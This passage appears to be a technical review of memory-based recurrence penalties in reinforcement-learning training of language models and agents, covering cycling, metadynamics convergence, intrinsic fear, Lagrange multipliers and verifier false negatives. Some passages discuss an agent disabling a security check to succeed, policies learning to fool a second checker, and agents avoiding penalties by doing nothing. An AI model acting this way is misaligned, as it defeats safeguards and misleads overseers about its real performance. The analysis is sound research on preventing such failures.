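Ng and colleagues also prove that adding any other form of term to the reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. In maths, the designer does know more. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0 minus a penalty of at most $b$, a right answer earns the most, however large $b$ is.

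If the penalty also applies to right answers that recur, they still earn at least $1-b$, which is more than wrong answers earn as long as $b$ is below 1. MEDS's cap of 0.2 would leave them with at least 0.8. Even without the cap, a penalty of $0.1\ln(c+1)$ takes about 22,000 copies to reach 1, or nearly 1,400 passes with 16 answers each. With partial credit, a penalty can reverse the order of the best and next-best responses if it exceeds the gap between their rewards. For example, a penalty of 0.2 on a perfect program that earns 1 can put it below a slightly flawed one that earns 0.9.

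These conditions protect the best policy only where that policy can reliably give right answers. Suppose an agent has two strategies. The first succeeds 60 per cent of the time and always fails in the same familiar way. The second succeeds 55 per cent of the time and fails in ways the memory has never recorded. If a success earns 1 and a familiar failure is penalized by 0.2, the first strategy earns $0.60 - 0.4\times0.2 = 0.52$ on average and the second earns 0.55. The penalty makes the less successful strategy the best policy, even though it applies only to failures.

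The loss has a limit. Let $S$ be the highest success rate that any available policy can reach. That policy fails on a share $1-S$ of its attempts and loses at most $b$ each time, so its average penalized reward is at least $S-b(1-S)$. Any policy that beats it must earn at least as much, and a policy's success rate is never below its penalized reward. The success rate of the new best policy is therefore at least

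$$S - b(1-S).$$

With $S=0.6$ and $b=0.2$, the loss is at most 8 percentage points. If some policy solves everything, the loss is zero.

The same limit applies to a network that shares its parameters across many prompts. Suppose one setting of the parameters always solves an easy problem and always makes a familiar error on a hard one. Its average reward is 0.50 without the penalty and 0.40 with a penalty of 0.2 for each familiar error. Another setting solves the easy problem 90 per cent of the time, never solves the hard one, and makes only new errors. It averages 0.45 and incurs no penalty, so the penalty makes it the better setting.

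GRPO can make this trade worse than the limit implies, because the limit assumes that training optimizes the penalized reward directly. GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so when every answer in a group is wrong, even small differences between penalties get full weight. A low cap on the penalty therefore doesn't stop a hard prompt from moving the shared parameters away from values that work for an easier one.

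PEARL scales advantages instead of changing the reward, but it could also lead training to favour the worse strategy. If the two strategies above are used equally often, the average success rate is 0.575. Without the division by the standard deviation, the first strategy has an average advantage of +0.025 and the second −0.025. If PEARL multiplies the first strategy's failures by its maximum of 2.72, that strategy's average drops to −0.37 and training favours the second. The success filter should usually prevent this, because a strategy that works 60 per cent of the time will also add many entries to the success bank.

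With a KL term, the optimum spreads probability over many answers, and the penalty changes that distribution even when right answers still have the highest reward. Potential-based shaping would leave it unchanged, because it adds the same amount to every response to a prompt and that amount cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Penalizing an error raises the odds of a right answer against that error, in line with the one-step theorem. But if the program penalizes a right answer by 0.2 and does not penalize a new error, then with $\eta=10$ the odds of the right answer against that error fall by a factor of about 7.4, even though the right answer still has the higher reward.

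### Two errors and no way out

So far we have treated the counts as fixed. In training, the policy determines which errors enter the memory, and the memory then changes the reward used to train the policy. An invented example shows what this feedback can do.

Suppose that the policy can reach only two answers to a problem, A and B, and both are wrong. The reference policy gives A 90 per cent of the time. On each pass the program draws 16 answers, updates the counts and moves the policy to the KL-regularised optimum for the new penalties, with $\eta=10$. To leave out luck, the counts use the expected number of each answer. The table gives A's share of the answers, in per cent, under three kinds of memory:

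| Pass | Last pass only, 0.02 per copy | All passes, $0.1\ln(c+1)$ | All passes, same formula with a cap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 41 | 60 | 76 |
| 3 | 94 | 76 | 89 |
| 4 | 35 | 75 | 90 |
| 5 | 96 | 75 | 90 |
| 6 | 32 | 75 | 90 |
| 7 | 97 | 75 | 90 |
| 8 | 31 | 75 | 90 |

With the short memory, the policy ends up alternating between A and B. A pass full of As raises the penalty on A, so the policy moves to B. The As then drop out of the memory, the penalty on B becomes the larger one, and the policy moves back. Each error returns once its copies have left the memory. When the penalty is halved to 0.01 per copy, the swings die out and A settles at about 78 per cent.

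Smaller updates can cycle too, because the memory lags behind the policy. When A's share has fallen to half, the memory still holds more As than Bs, so the penalty keeps pushing A down. For a table of scores trained by gradient steps, small swings around an even split grow when $\delta\lambda nW^2$ exceeds about 20, where $\delta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the penalty per copy, $n$ is the number of rollouts per pass and $W$ is the number of passes in memory, including the current one. With $\delta=1$, $\lambda=0.02$ and $n=16$, the swings grow when the memory covers eight or more passes, so a longer memory can make training less steady. If the penalty grows linearly with the number of copies and the program never deletes anything from memory, the swings neither grow nor die out.

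With the capped memory, training settles because both errors have reached the cap by the fourth pass, so their penalties are equal and cancel. The KL term has by then returned the policy to where it started. MEDS has no KL term, so its policy would stop wherever it was when the second error reached the cap. Both outcomes are less useful because the penalty no longer pushes the policy toward a third answer.

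GRPO's normalization makes the cap more important. Suppose a long memory holds 1,000 copies of one error and 1,100 of another. Without a cap, their logarithmic penalties are nearly equal, at 0.691 and 0.700. But in a group of 16 wrong answers, eight with each error, the advantages are still +1 and −1, the same as for penalties of 0 and 0.2. The advantages stay this large until the penalties are exactly equal, which can happen with a cap but almost never happens with a logarithm alone.

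Real problems have more than two wrong answers, so reaching the cap on every wrong answer takes longer. If a problem had 50 wrong answers, each in its own cluster, filling every cluster to seven members would take at least 22 passes of 16 rollouts. The diversity measurements of Liu and colleagues run to about step 100, which is only three to five passes and too few to show whether MEDS settles or cycles.

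### A precedent from molecular simulation

Chemists have used history-dependent penalties for over two decades, and one version provably converges. A simulated molecule can stay stuck in one shape because reaching another means crossing an energy barrier. *Metadynamics*, which Laio and Parrinello introduced in 2002, describes the molecule's shape by one or a few numbers, such as the angles between its parts. At regular intervals, the program adds a small hill of extra energy at the current values of those numbers. As these hills accumulate, the shapes the molecule has already visited become less favourable, and it moves to new ones.

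The original method uses hills of constant height. The accumulated energy, or *bias*, then never settles. It keeps fluctuating around the correct value, with an average error proportional to the square root of the rate at which the program adds energy. *Well-tempered metadynamics* solves this by making the hills shrink. Barducci, Bussi and Parrinello (2008), in *Well-tempered metadynamics*, define the bias at position $s$ as

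$$V_t(s) = \Delta T\,\ln\bigl(1+\tfrac{\omega}{\Delta T}\,N_t(s)\bigr),$$

where $N_t(s)$ is the time the simulation has spent at $s$ up to time $t$, $\omega$ is the initial rate of adding energy, and $\Delta T$ controls how quickly the hills shrink. If $\omega$ and $\Delta T$ both equal $\alpha$, this is $\alpha\ln(N+1)$, the same formula as MEDS's penalty without the cap.

With $\alpha=0.1$, the first copy of an error adds 0.069 to the penalty, the tenth adds 0.0095 and the hundredth adds 0.0010. The increments shrink as $1/t$ because the number of visits to each place grows in proportion to time. Barducci and colleagues explain that this decay is fast enough for the bias to converge and slow enough for the result not to depend on where it started. The sum of the increments $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$ grows without limit, so later visits can always correct the effects of chance early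 in training.

The bias itself keeps growing, and only the differences between places settle. They stop changing once the bias rises equally fast everywhere. That rate is the probability of being at $s$ times the current hill height, which is proportional to $e^{-V(s)/\Delta T}$. At temperature $T$, a molecule with free energy $F(s)$ is at $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{-(F(s)+V(s))/T}$. Setting the rates equal and solving for $V$ gives the final distribution

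$$P(s) \propto e^{-F(s)/(T+\Delta T)}.$$

The molecule behaves as if it were at the higher temperature $T+\Delta T$. It visits rare shapes more often than at $T$, but still less often than common ones. In the example with two errors, $1/\eta$ corresponds to $T$ and $\alpha$ to $\Delta T$. Both are 0.1, so the final odds are the square root of the reference odds. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, as shown in the middle column of the table.

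Barducci and colleagues tested the method on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule with two stable shapes. Across 100 independent simulations, the average error shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ after an initial period. *Convergence of metadynamics* (2019) instead examines adding energy at a constant rate. In that case, the average bias gives a systematically wrong answer unless the rest of the molecule adjusts much faster than the variable that the program biases. This error goes to zero as the rate of adding energy does.

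Dama, Parrinello and Voth supplied the theoretical basis for convergence in 2014. Badanin and Rogacheva (2026), in *On the Convergence of Metadynamics with Gaussian Hills*, set out their three conditions:

1. The region must be finite, each hill must add a positive amount of energy on average, and $\Delta T$ must be finite.
2. Some possible pattern of visits must raise the bias equally everywhere.
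3. The hill function must be positive semidefinite, which rules out shapes that would amplify an uneven pattern of visits instead of flattening it.

The second condition is easy to break. Badanin and Rogacheva prove convergence for the usual bell-shaped hills when the variable is periodic, like an angle. On an interval, every hill near an end extends partly outside it, and the bias equation has no ordinary stationary solution. The distribution the equation describes gradually collapses onto finitely many isolated points.

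A hill corresponds to the increase in penalty that one stored error causes for similar errors. In MEDS, an error raises the penalty by the same amount for everything in its cluster and for nothing outside it. If the clusters never changed and the penalty had no cap, this rule would seem to meet all three conditions, since equal numbers of visits to each cluster would raise every penalty at the same rate. A softer measure of similarity could have the same problem as the bell-shaped hills, because unusual errors have fewer neighbours to raise their penalty.

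### What a proof for MEDS or PEARL would need

The metadynamics proof doesn't apply to either method. Liu and colleagues prove only the one-step theorem, in which the counts are fixed, and Yang and colleagues offer no theorem.

One obstacle for MEDS is that HDBSCAN reclusters the memory as it grows, so an error's penalty can jump when clusters merge or split, and the increments then no longer shrink steadily. Training on other prompts also keeps changing how likely the policy is to make each error, whereas a molecule's free energy stays the same throughout a simulation. A molecule returns to equilibrium by itself between hills if the program adds them slowly enough, but a policy changes only through gradient updates, and normalization can keep those updates large even when the penalties barely differ.

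Proofs for systems with two learning processes often require one to be much slower than the other. Harutyunyan and colleagues, for example, argue that their changing potential converges if the step size for the main task shrinks to zero relative to the step size for the potential, so that the policy barely changes as the potential adapts. A similar proof for MEDS would need the policy to change less and less from one pass to the next. *Equilibrium free energies from non-equilibrium metadynamics* (Bussi, Laio and Parrinello, 2008) instead maps metadynamics to a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the present state. The equivalent for a training run would be to treat the policy and its error memory as one combined state.

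PEARL is less likely to cycle like the example, because with pass-or-fail rewards it does nothing on such a problem. When it deletes an old failure, the ordinary negative advantage remains, so deleting it never makes the error attractive. But PEARL's penalties don't shrink over time either, because they depend on a cluster's share of the remembered failures, not on a growing count. In the run without the success filter, the extra penalty was still active in 40 per cent of the last 100 updates. Yang and colleagues also keep the learning rate constant, whereas the classic convergence result for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, requires the rate to fall to zero.

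## Can a remembered penalty stop an agent repeating a dangerous failure?

Remembered penalties have made dangerous failures rarer in simulations, but none of the methods below rules them out. The penalty for a wrong maths answer can grow slowly because the answer does no harm during training, but an agent that deletes files has to stop deleting them after very few mistakes. It also needs a reason to keep working, since it could otherwise avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

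### Intrinsic fear

Intrinsic fear, a method first published in 2016, addresses an agent's tendency to forget which actions are dangerous. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The network learns from past experience stored in a replay buffer. Once the agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, it stops adding new examples of it to the buffer, and the old ones drop out. Further training can then raise the network's low estimates for the dangerous actions, leading the agent to try them again.

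Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, point out that a larger negative reward doesn't stop an agent repeating a catastrophe, since the penalty is lost when the experience leaves the replay buffer. Keeping every experience doesn't solve the problem either, because catastrophes then make up an ever smaller share of the data.

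They add a second network, the *fear model*, with its own memory. After a catastrophe, the program puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. The danger buffer never drops anything. The fear model trains on batches drawn half from each buffer, and learns to output a number $F(s)$ between 0 and 1 for the chance that state $s$ will soon lead to a catastrophe. The DQN then learns to predict

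$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $Q$ the DQN's own estimate and $\lambda$ the *fear factor*. The penalty therefore applies to states that come before a catastrophe, when the agent can still turn back.

The half-and-half batches make $F$ overstate the danger. If 1 per cent of all stored states came from the run-up to a catastrophe, a perfectly trained fear model would give 0.84 to a state that led to one only 5 per cent of the time.

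Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the cost of this caution. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger states. The policy that is best under the penalty then earns, per step, at least

$$\eta^* - \lambda\varepsilon,$$

where $\eta^*$ is the best possible average reward. The argument is the one that limited the harm from a recurrence penalty earlier. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the loss is at most 0.005. With $\lambda=40$, it could be 0.4, which is a weak guarantee. The theorem also says nothing about how many catastrophes happen during training.

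The main test was a toy game, Adventure Seeker, in which a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands but dies if it steps off the edge. A plain DQN soon learned to stay on the hill, but with more training it switched to always moving uphill and kept dying. With a fear factor of 40 and a danger zone of five steps, every agent stopped dying within 14 runs.

In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a five-step danger zone worked on some runs and failed on others. On the failed runs, the fear model gave its warning only when the pole was already certain to fall, so Lipton and colleagues widened the zone to 20 steps. They also tried replaying catastrophes more often without a fear model to give early warning, but this did no better than the plain DQN.

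With a fear factor of 0.5, the method raised the score on each of three Atari games. In Freeway, the plain DQN got no reward in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with the fear model learned to cross the road. In Asteroids, the agent with the fear model also lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, it lost lives about as often as the plain DQN, perhaps because the extra points outweighed the penalty.

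### One number that remembers violations

*Constrained reinforcement learning* starts from a limit instead of a penalty. The designer asks for the highest reward $J$ among policies whose average cost $J_C$, such as the share of episodes with a violation, is at most $d$. The program trains the policy on $J-\lambda J_C$ and adjusts the price $\lambda$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, after each update:

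$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + K_I\,(J_C - d)\bigr).$$

The multiplier is the only memory of past violations. It rises while the violation rate exceeds the limit and falls while the rate is below it. The table shows ten updates with invented violation rates, a limit of 5 per cent and $K_I=2$.

| Update | Episodes with a violation | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
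| 1 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0% | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 2% | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 6% | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 12% | 0.38 | 0.52 |

In the third column, $\lambda$ is highest just as violations fall to the limit. Violations don't need to fall further, but the penalty is still large enough to push them to zero, which usually reduces reward. $\lambda$ then decreases until violations rise above the limit again.

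Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identify this as a known fault of controllers that respond only to accumulated error. They add a term proportional to the current excess, $K_P(J_C-d)$. The last column shows its effect with $K_P=2$ and the same violation rates, although in a real run a different penalty would change those rates too. The penalty starts high and is already falling before violations reach the limit. They also add a term that responds to how fast the cost is rising, so it can act before the policy crosses the limit.

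They tested this on Safety Gym, where simulated robots head for a goal among hazards. The plain update overshot or oscillated in most environments. Raising $K_I$ removed the swings in cost, but $\lambda$ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. With the proportional term, most oscillations shrank to the level of noise, and rewards stayed fairly high over a wide range of $K_I$.

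That robustness may not hold with several limits at once. In a task with several interacting constraints, *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of settings kept costs close to their limits. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that the policy may break its limits while the multiplier is still adapting. In the table, violations take three updates to fall to 5 per cent.

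### Multipliers in language-model training

Developers of language models already use such multipliers. *Leash* (2025) uses one to control answer length. In one run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a target of about 4,000 tokens, $\lambda$ rose when the average answer was longer than the target and fell when it was shorter. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes an earlier method, Safe RLHF, that adjusts a multiplier in the same way to limit harmful answers, using a second model to score the harm.

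When all rollouts in a group earn the same task reward, GRPO's normalization cancels out the size of the penalty for breaking a rule, as it does in MEDS's all-wrong groups, so raising the penalty's multiplier changes nothing. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) instead normalize the reward and each cost separately and apply the multipliers afterwards. If four of 16 such rollouts break a rule, each of the four gets an advantage of −0.17 with a multiplier of 0.1 and −0.87 with a multiplier of 0.5. In a small grid world with lava and a limit of 1 per cent on each kind of violation, separate normalization gave steadier training than normalizing the combined reward. They also report that policies kept closer to their limits in simulated driving and a maths task, with no loss of task performance.

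Normalizing MEDS's penalty separately from the task reward would likewise let the designer decide how much it matters in all-wrong groups.

The swings also matter at the end of training, because developers deploy the last policy. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, note that standard updates may find a good policy only on average over the run. They correct each update with a prediction of the next gradient. They prove that the last policy then converges to the best one in an idealized setting, and comes close to it when a neural network represents the policy.

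### How large the penalty must be

For failures that must never happen, a large enough fixed penalty works in theory. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that there is a finite threshold $p^*$. With any penalty above it, every optimal policy avoids failure whenever that is possible, and earns as much as the best safe policy. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that each action has one definite outcome, and that an agent past saving fails within at most $T$ steps. For time measured in steps, the threshold is

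$$p^* = \left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $R_U$ is the highest reward per step once failure is unavoidable. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for an action that leaves failure unavoidable, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for an action that leaves it avoidable. $V_{\min}$ is the least that the best safe policy earns from any state where failure is still avoidable. The penalty has to outweigh everything the agent could collect on its way to failure, even after discounting multiplies it by $\gamma^T$.

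The threshold grows very quickly the longer failure is delayed. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the worst case for rewards between 0 and 1, where $R_U$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are 1 and the other two terms are 0, the threshold is about 10 if failure follows within 5 steps, 82 within 20 steps and 2,150 within 50. Penalizing the earliest sign of an unavoidable failure is therefore better than penalizing the crash.

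For a simulated satellite with $\gamma=0.6$, a reward of 1 for being near the right height, at any speed, required a penalty of 111. A reward that discouraged speed and thrust required a penalty of 136. When the satellite earned reward only for reaching its proper orbit, any penalty above zero was enough.

However, a fixed penalty can't hold failures at a chosen rate above zero. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the agent is allowed to take a risky action 10 per cent of the time. With a penalty below 10 it always takes the risk, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10 it has no preference, so it might take the risk any fraction of the time. A multiplier that keeps crossing such a threshold will make the policy switch between always and never taking the risk.

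A capped recurrence penalty is poorly suited to dangerous failures because the cap may be below the threshold needed to deter them. Suppose an agent completes a task 50 per cent of the time by safe means and 90 per cent of the time if it first disables a security check. With a reward of 1 for success, the penalty for disabling the check has to exceed 0.4, so a penalty capped at 0.2 will never be enough. Without the cap, $0.1\ln(c+1)$ passes 0.4 only after 54 recorded violations. If the memory stores only failed tasks, it will miss most violations, because the agent usually succeeds after disabling the check. PEARL's success filter could even remove the penalty, since the same step often appears in successful rollouts.

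Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy. Their proof treats the values of safe and unsafe states as independent, but in a network both values depend on shared parameters.

### When the penalty takes over

A penalty large enough to prevent failures can also stop an agent from doing its task. Even a penalty meant only to limit length can have this effect. *LACONIC* (2026) reports that a penalty proportional to response length drives a language model towards extremely short responses.

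*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that a penalty alone can teach an agent to do nothing. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-30B to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step. One version received only a penalty for steps that caused an error, with no reward for a finished proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero on all three seeds, because a policy that attempts nothing makes no errors. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*. When they added credit for progress, one seed reached a perfect score, but the other two still collapsed. Three versions with credit and no penalty kept working on every seed.

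Their remedy keeps the reward for success and adds a fixed penalty on the action that breaks a rule. It has four parts:

- The penalty applies to a bad action that a program can check, never to a lack of progress.
- The reward for completing the task stays in place throughout.
- Each penalty comes with a credit for the correct alternative, such as reading a file before overwriting it.
- A few scripted demonstrations make sure that the policy sometimes produces the correct action, since a credit cannot reinforce an action that never occurs.

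The program normalizes the rule signal separately from the task reward, as Girgis and colleagues do, and phases it out once the policy follows the rules. Agents trained only on outcomes broke a rule in nearly every episode of the system-administration and customer-service tasks. Agents trained with the full method completed nearly all episodes without violations, and task success stayed high.

TerminalBench, where an agent types commands into a real shell, gave these results for a 4-billion-parameter model over five seeds:

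| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |
| Task success | 12.2% ± 7.6 | 9.7% ± 6.0 |

The agent did not avoid violations by doing less. But the model could rarely solve these tasks in either version, so the experiment can't show whether a capable agent would solve fewer tasks to stay within the rules.

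The theorem-proving experiment supports the warning better than the remedy, because none of its five versions combined the penalty with an ordinary reward for success. On τ-bench, a set of simulated airline customer-service tasks, general rules such as "confirm before calling" led the agent to stop making the calls within a handful of training iterations. Rules taken from the airline's own policy avoided this collapse but did not beat training on outcomes alone. These results fit poorly with Li and Shi's advice to penalize breaches of rules that don't affect success, because the rules that caused the collapse were the ones unrelated to success.

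A recurrence penalty could discourage inaction in a way that a fixed penalty cannot. If the memory also records episodes in which the agent did nothing, the penalty for inaction rises with repetition, as it does for any other failure. The agent can still avoid the penalty by doing nothing if the memory records only forbidden actions. Li and Shi did not test a penalty that grows in this way.

### Steering a robot away from old falls

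A memory of failures can also act without changing the reward. Miao (2026), in *Learning From Failures*, stores the last steps of each simulated episode that ends in a fall or collision. At every step, the policy proposes several candidate actions, usually five or ten. The program looks up stored states similar to the present one, keeps those that led to the lowest returns, and scores each candidate by

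$$S_i = D_i - \lambda_{\text{risk}}\,\rho_i.$$

$D_i$ measures how far the candidate is from the remembered failures, and $\rho_i$ is a risk estimate from a network trained on those failures. The robot takes the action with the highest score. Remembered failures therefore change which experience the robot collects, but not the reward for that experience.

Miao added this memory to three standard algorithms on four simulated walking and hopping tasks, with five seeds each. On average, the robots needed 33 per cent less training experience to match the plain algorithm's best score. The reduction ranged from 2 to 62 per cent across the twelve pairings of algorithm and task. Early in training on a humanoid, episodes lasted 829 steps out of a possible 1,000, compared with 431 without the memory. That suggests fewer early falls, though Miao does not count how often the same kind of fall happened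 again.

Performance here too depended on how similarity was defined. In tests on a one-legged hopper, a distance threshold of 0.03 worked well. At 0.01, the program found too few matches and early learning was slower. At 0.50, the program treated so many situations as dangerous that the robot became overcautious and reached a much lower best score.

A real two-legged robot running a policy trained with this memory also climbed a flight of stairs with 10-centimetre steps in about seven seconds. Miao did not run the plain algorithm's policy on the robot because that policy had already done poorly in a second simulator, so the memory's benefit on a real robot has not been measured.

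### What makes the penalty rise

Intrinsic fear raises the penalty when the present state resembles the run-up to a past catastrophe. A multiplier raises it when the total of recent violations is too high, whatever their kind, and a recurrence penalty when similar failures have piled up. The three can disagree completely about the same action:

| Situation | Intrinsic fear | Multiplier | Recurrence penalty |
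|---|---|---|---|
| First failure of a new kind | Low, unless the state looks like earlier danger | High if other violations are common | Zero |
| An old failure returns after a long safe period | Still high if the fear model keeps training on its danger buffer | Low or zero | As high as before, unless the program has deleted the entries |
| The agent comes close to failing but recovers | High | Unchanged | Unchanged |

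The middle row matters most for a danger the agent has learned to avoid. In the worked example, the multiplier $\lambda$ falls by 0.10 with each violation-free update, so it drops from 0.56 to zero in six updates. The agent can then repeat an old failure without extra penalty until violations exceed the limit again.

Setting the limit to zero removes this weakness. The multiplier can then never fall, and it becomes a running total of violations times a constant. With a separate multiplier for each kind of failure, it is equivalent to a recurrence penalty that grows in proportion to the number of failures of that kind. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly does this by training a network to give each state its own multiplier. The standard update made training oscillate severely. The method stabilises training by adding a penalty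 on the square of the violation, which takes effect before the multipliers adjust, and by training the network towards a fixed target at each step.

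## When does a growing penalty mislead training?

A recurrence penalty relies on the assumptions that a frequent failure is a real failure and that the program has grouped it with others of its kind. If either assumption is false, the error in the reward grows with every repeat. Even if both are true, problems arise because the penalty makes one error less likely without specifically making the right answer more likely.

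### Correct answers that the checker rejects

In the four-answer example from the discussion of the theorem, the checker might reject A, the answer with three copies in memory, because of its format even though A is correct. This is a *false negative*. The policy would then give a correct answer 70 per cent of the time, but the checker would accept only 10 per cent of its answers.

| | No penalty | Penalty by count | Same penalty for every marked error |
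|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 0.100 | 0.230 | 0.332 |
| A: correct but rejected | 0.600 | 0.307 | 0.445 |
| B and C: wrong | 0.300 | 0.463 | 0.223 |
| True success | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The graded penalty cuts true success from 0.70 to 0.54, but the checker's reported success rate more than doubles, so the training curve looks healthy.

The theorem's covariance condition explains the loss. When answers are scored by true correctness instead of the checker's reward, a penalty helps only if it is smaller on average for correct answers than for wrong ones. Here the largest penalty goes to a correct answer. With these counts, the graded penalty would do no harm only if the checker accepted at least 58 per cent of the correct answers. The uniform penalty is safe as long as the checker never accepts a wrong answer, but GRPO's normalization cancels it.

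Real checkers usually exceed the 58 per cent mark on average. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common rule-based checkers on maths answers and found that they rejected 14 per cent of the correct ones. The share was higher for answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

The rejections are unevenly distributed, which the average does not show. For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and had two language models judge them again. Both models judged 38.5 per cent of them correct, and a manual check of 200 of those confirmed all but one. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 hard questions. About 20 per cent of its rollouts were correct answers marked wrong, and by the end of training 47 per cent of the questions had produced at least one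 such rollout. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), cites a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures in the same group of eight rollouts, though shared difficulty may explain part of it.

Groups in which the checker marks every answer wrong are the most exposed to its errors. Early in that training run, the checker marked every answer wrong for 50 per cent of the questions, while the language models did so for only 35 per cent. Three in ten of the checker's all-wrong groups therefore contained a correct answer. With a recurrence penalty, such a group produces an update, and if the rejected correct answer is the most common one, normalization makes the real errors more likely.

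Checker faults also tend to recur, because they come from fixed rules. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote known answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four checkers, which accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent. In the default configuration of one popular library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a rejection. Models don't produce these variants at the rates Xin tested, so the percentages are not error rates for training. But if the checker rejects answers that end with a full stop, a policy that habitually adds one would lose its reward every time, and the memory would record a very common error. If the checker wrongly rejects 20 per cent of the answers to some problem, about three correct answers enter MEDS's memory on each pass. If they all fell into one cluster, it would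 reach the seven-member cap on the third pass.

Models often learn to work around such faults in ordinary training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and became nearly as accurate as with a sound checker, but took longer to get there. A recurrence penalty might speed up this switch, since the accepted form of the answer also gains in the table.

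When the answer key is wrong, the model has no accepted answer to switch to. If the accepted answer is removed from the example, the correct answer A has 67 per cent of the probability and the checker rejects every answer. Ordinary training leaves A at 67 per cent, while the graded penalty cuts it to 40 per cent.

The best available remedy is to recheck rejected answers with a small language model. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, this raised average accuracy from 55.0 to 57.3 per cent and lengthened training by about a quarter. According to Gupta and Joshi, Xu and colleagues' specialised checker produced a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6 per cent longer. An error memory could reduce the computation further, because the program would need to recheck only a few answers in each cluster before letting that cluster's penalty grow.

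A policy can learn to fool a second checker, as happened when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one for the task. If the second checker decides only what enters the memory, fooling it lets the policy avoid a deduction but doesn't earn a reward for a wrong answer.

### Near misses in a bad cluster

Penalizing a near miss such as response B2 also makes the model less likely to use that response's method, which is nearly correct and could lead to the right answer.

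Whether the method survives depends on how often it works. If it succeeds on a share $s$ of attempts and each failure loses $p$, its average reward is

$$s - (1-s)\,p.$$

A wrong approach not yet in the memory earns 0, so training ranks it above the promising one whenever $s$ is below $p/(1+p)$.

Suppose the promising method works 12 per cent of the time. If its near misses form their own cluster of two, MEDS deducts 0.110 from each, and the method's average reward is still +0.02. If the cluster also contains five hopeless attempts, the deduction rises to 0.2 and the average falls to −0.06, so training discourages the best route to the answer.

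Splitting one error across several clusters is usually the less harmful mistake, because it mostly makes the penalty too small. A designer who doubts the clustering should therefore prefer small clusters, though normalization can still reward an error that the clustering has split off.

Liu and colleagues checked their clusters only against broad categories of error, so it is unclear how often real clusters mix near misses with attempts that are far from correct.

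Comparing failures with successes is the most promising correction. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model's internal representations of correct solutions lay much closer together than those of failed ones. The experiment did not test whether near misses lie close to the correct solutions. If they do, the program could identify them by distance and exempt them from the penalty. PEARL already exempts decisions that recur in successes. Neither approach works on a problem that the policy has never solved.

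A lower cap on the penalty protects more methods. With a cap of 0.2, a method has to work at least one time in six to earn more reward on average than an untried error, while with a cap of 0.04, one time in 26 is enough. But when every answer in a group is wrong, normalization removes this protection.

### Where the freed probability goes

Now suppose that the checker is right and A is a real error. Under the graded penalty, A's probability falls by 0.293. The right answer gains 0.130, or 44 per cent of what A lost, and the rest goes to errors B and C. On a problem that the policy cannot solve at all, all of the lost probability goes to other errors. If the right answer is removed from the example, the entropy of the answers rises from 0.79 to 1.01 while success stays at zero. This *displacement* of one error by others makes the errors more varied without bringing the policy closer to a solution.

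Decugis and colleagues attribute this to an asymmetry between raising and lowering a sampled token's score. Raising it concentrates probability on that token, whereas lowering it frees probability without directing it to any particular token. Under plain gradient steps, most of the freed probability goes to tokens that were already likely. Adam, the optimiser they analyse, rescales each step, so when the advantages in a batch sum to a negative number, it moves the output weights of all unsampled tokens by about the same amount. This makes even implausible tokens more likely.

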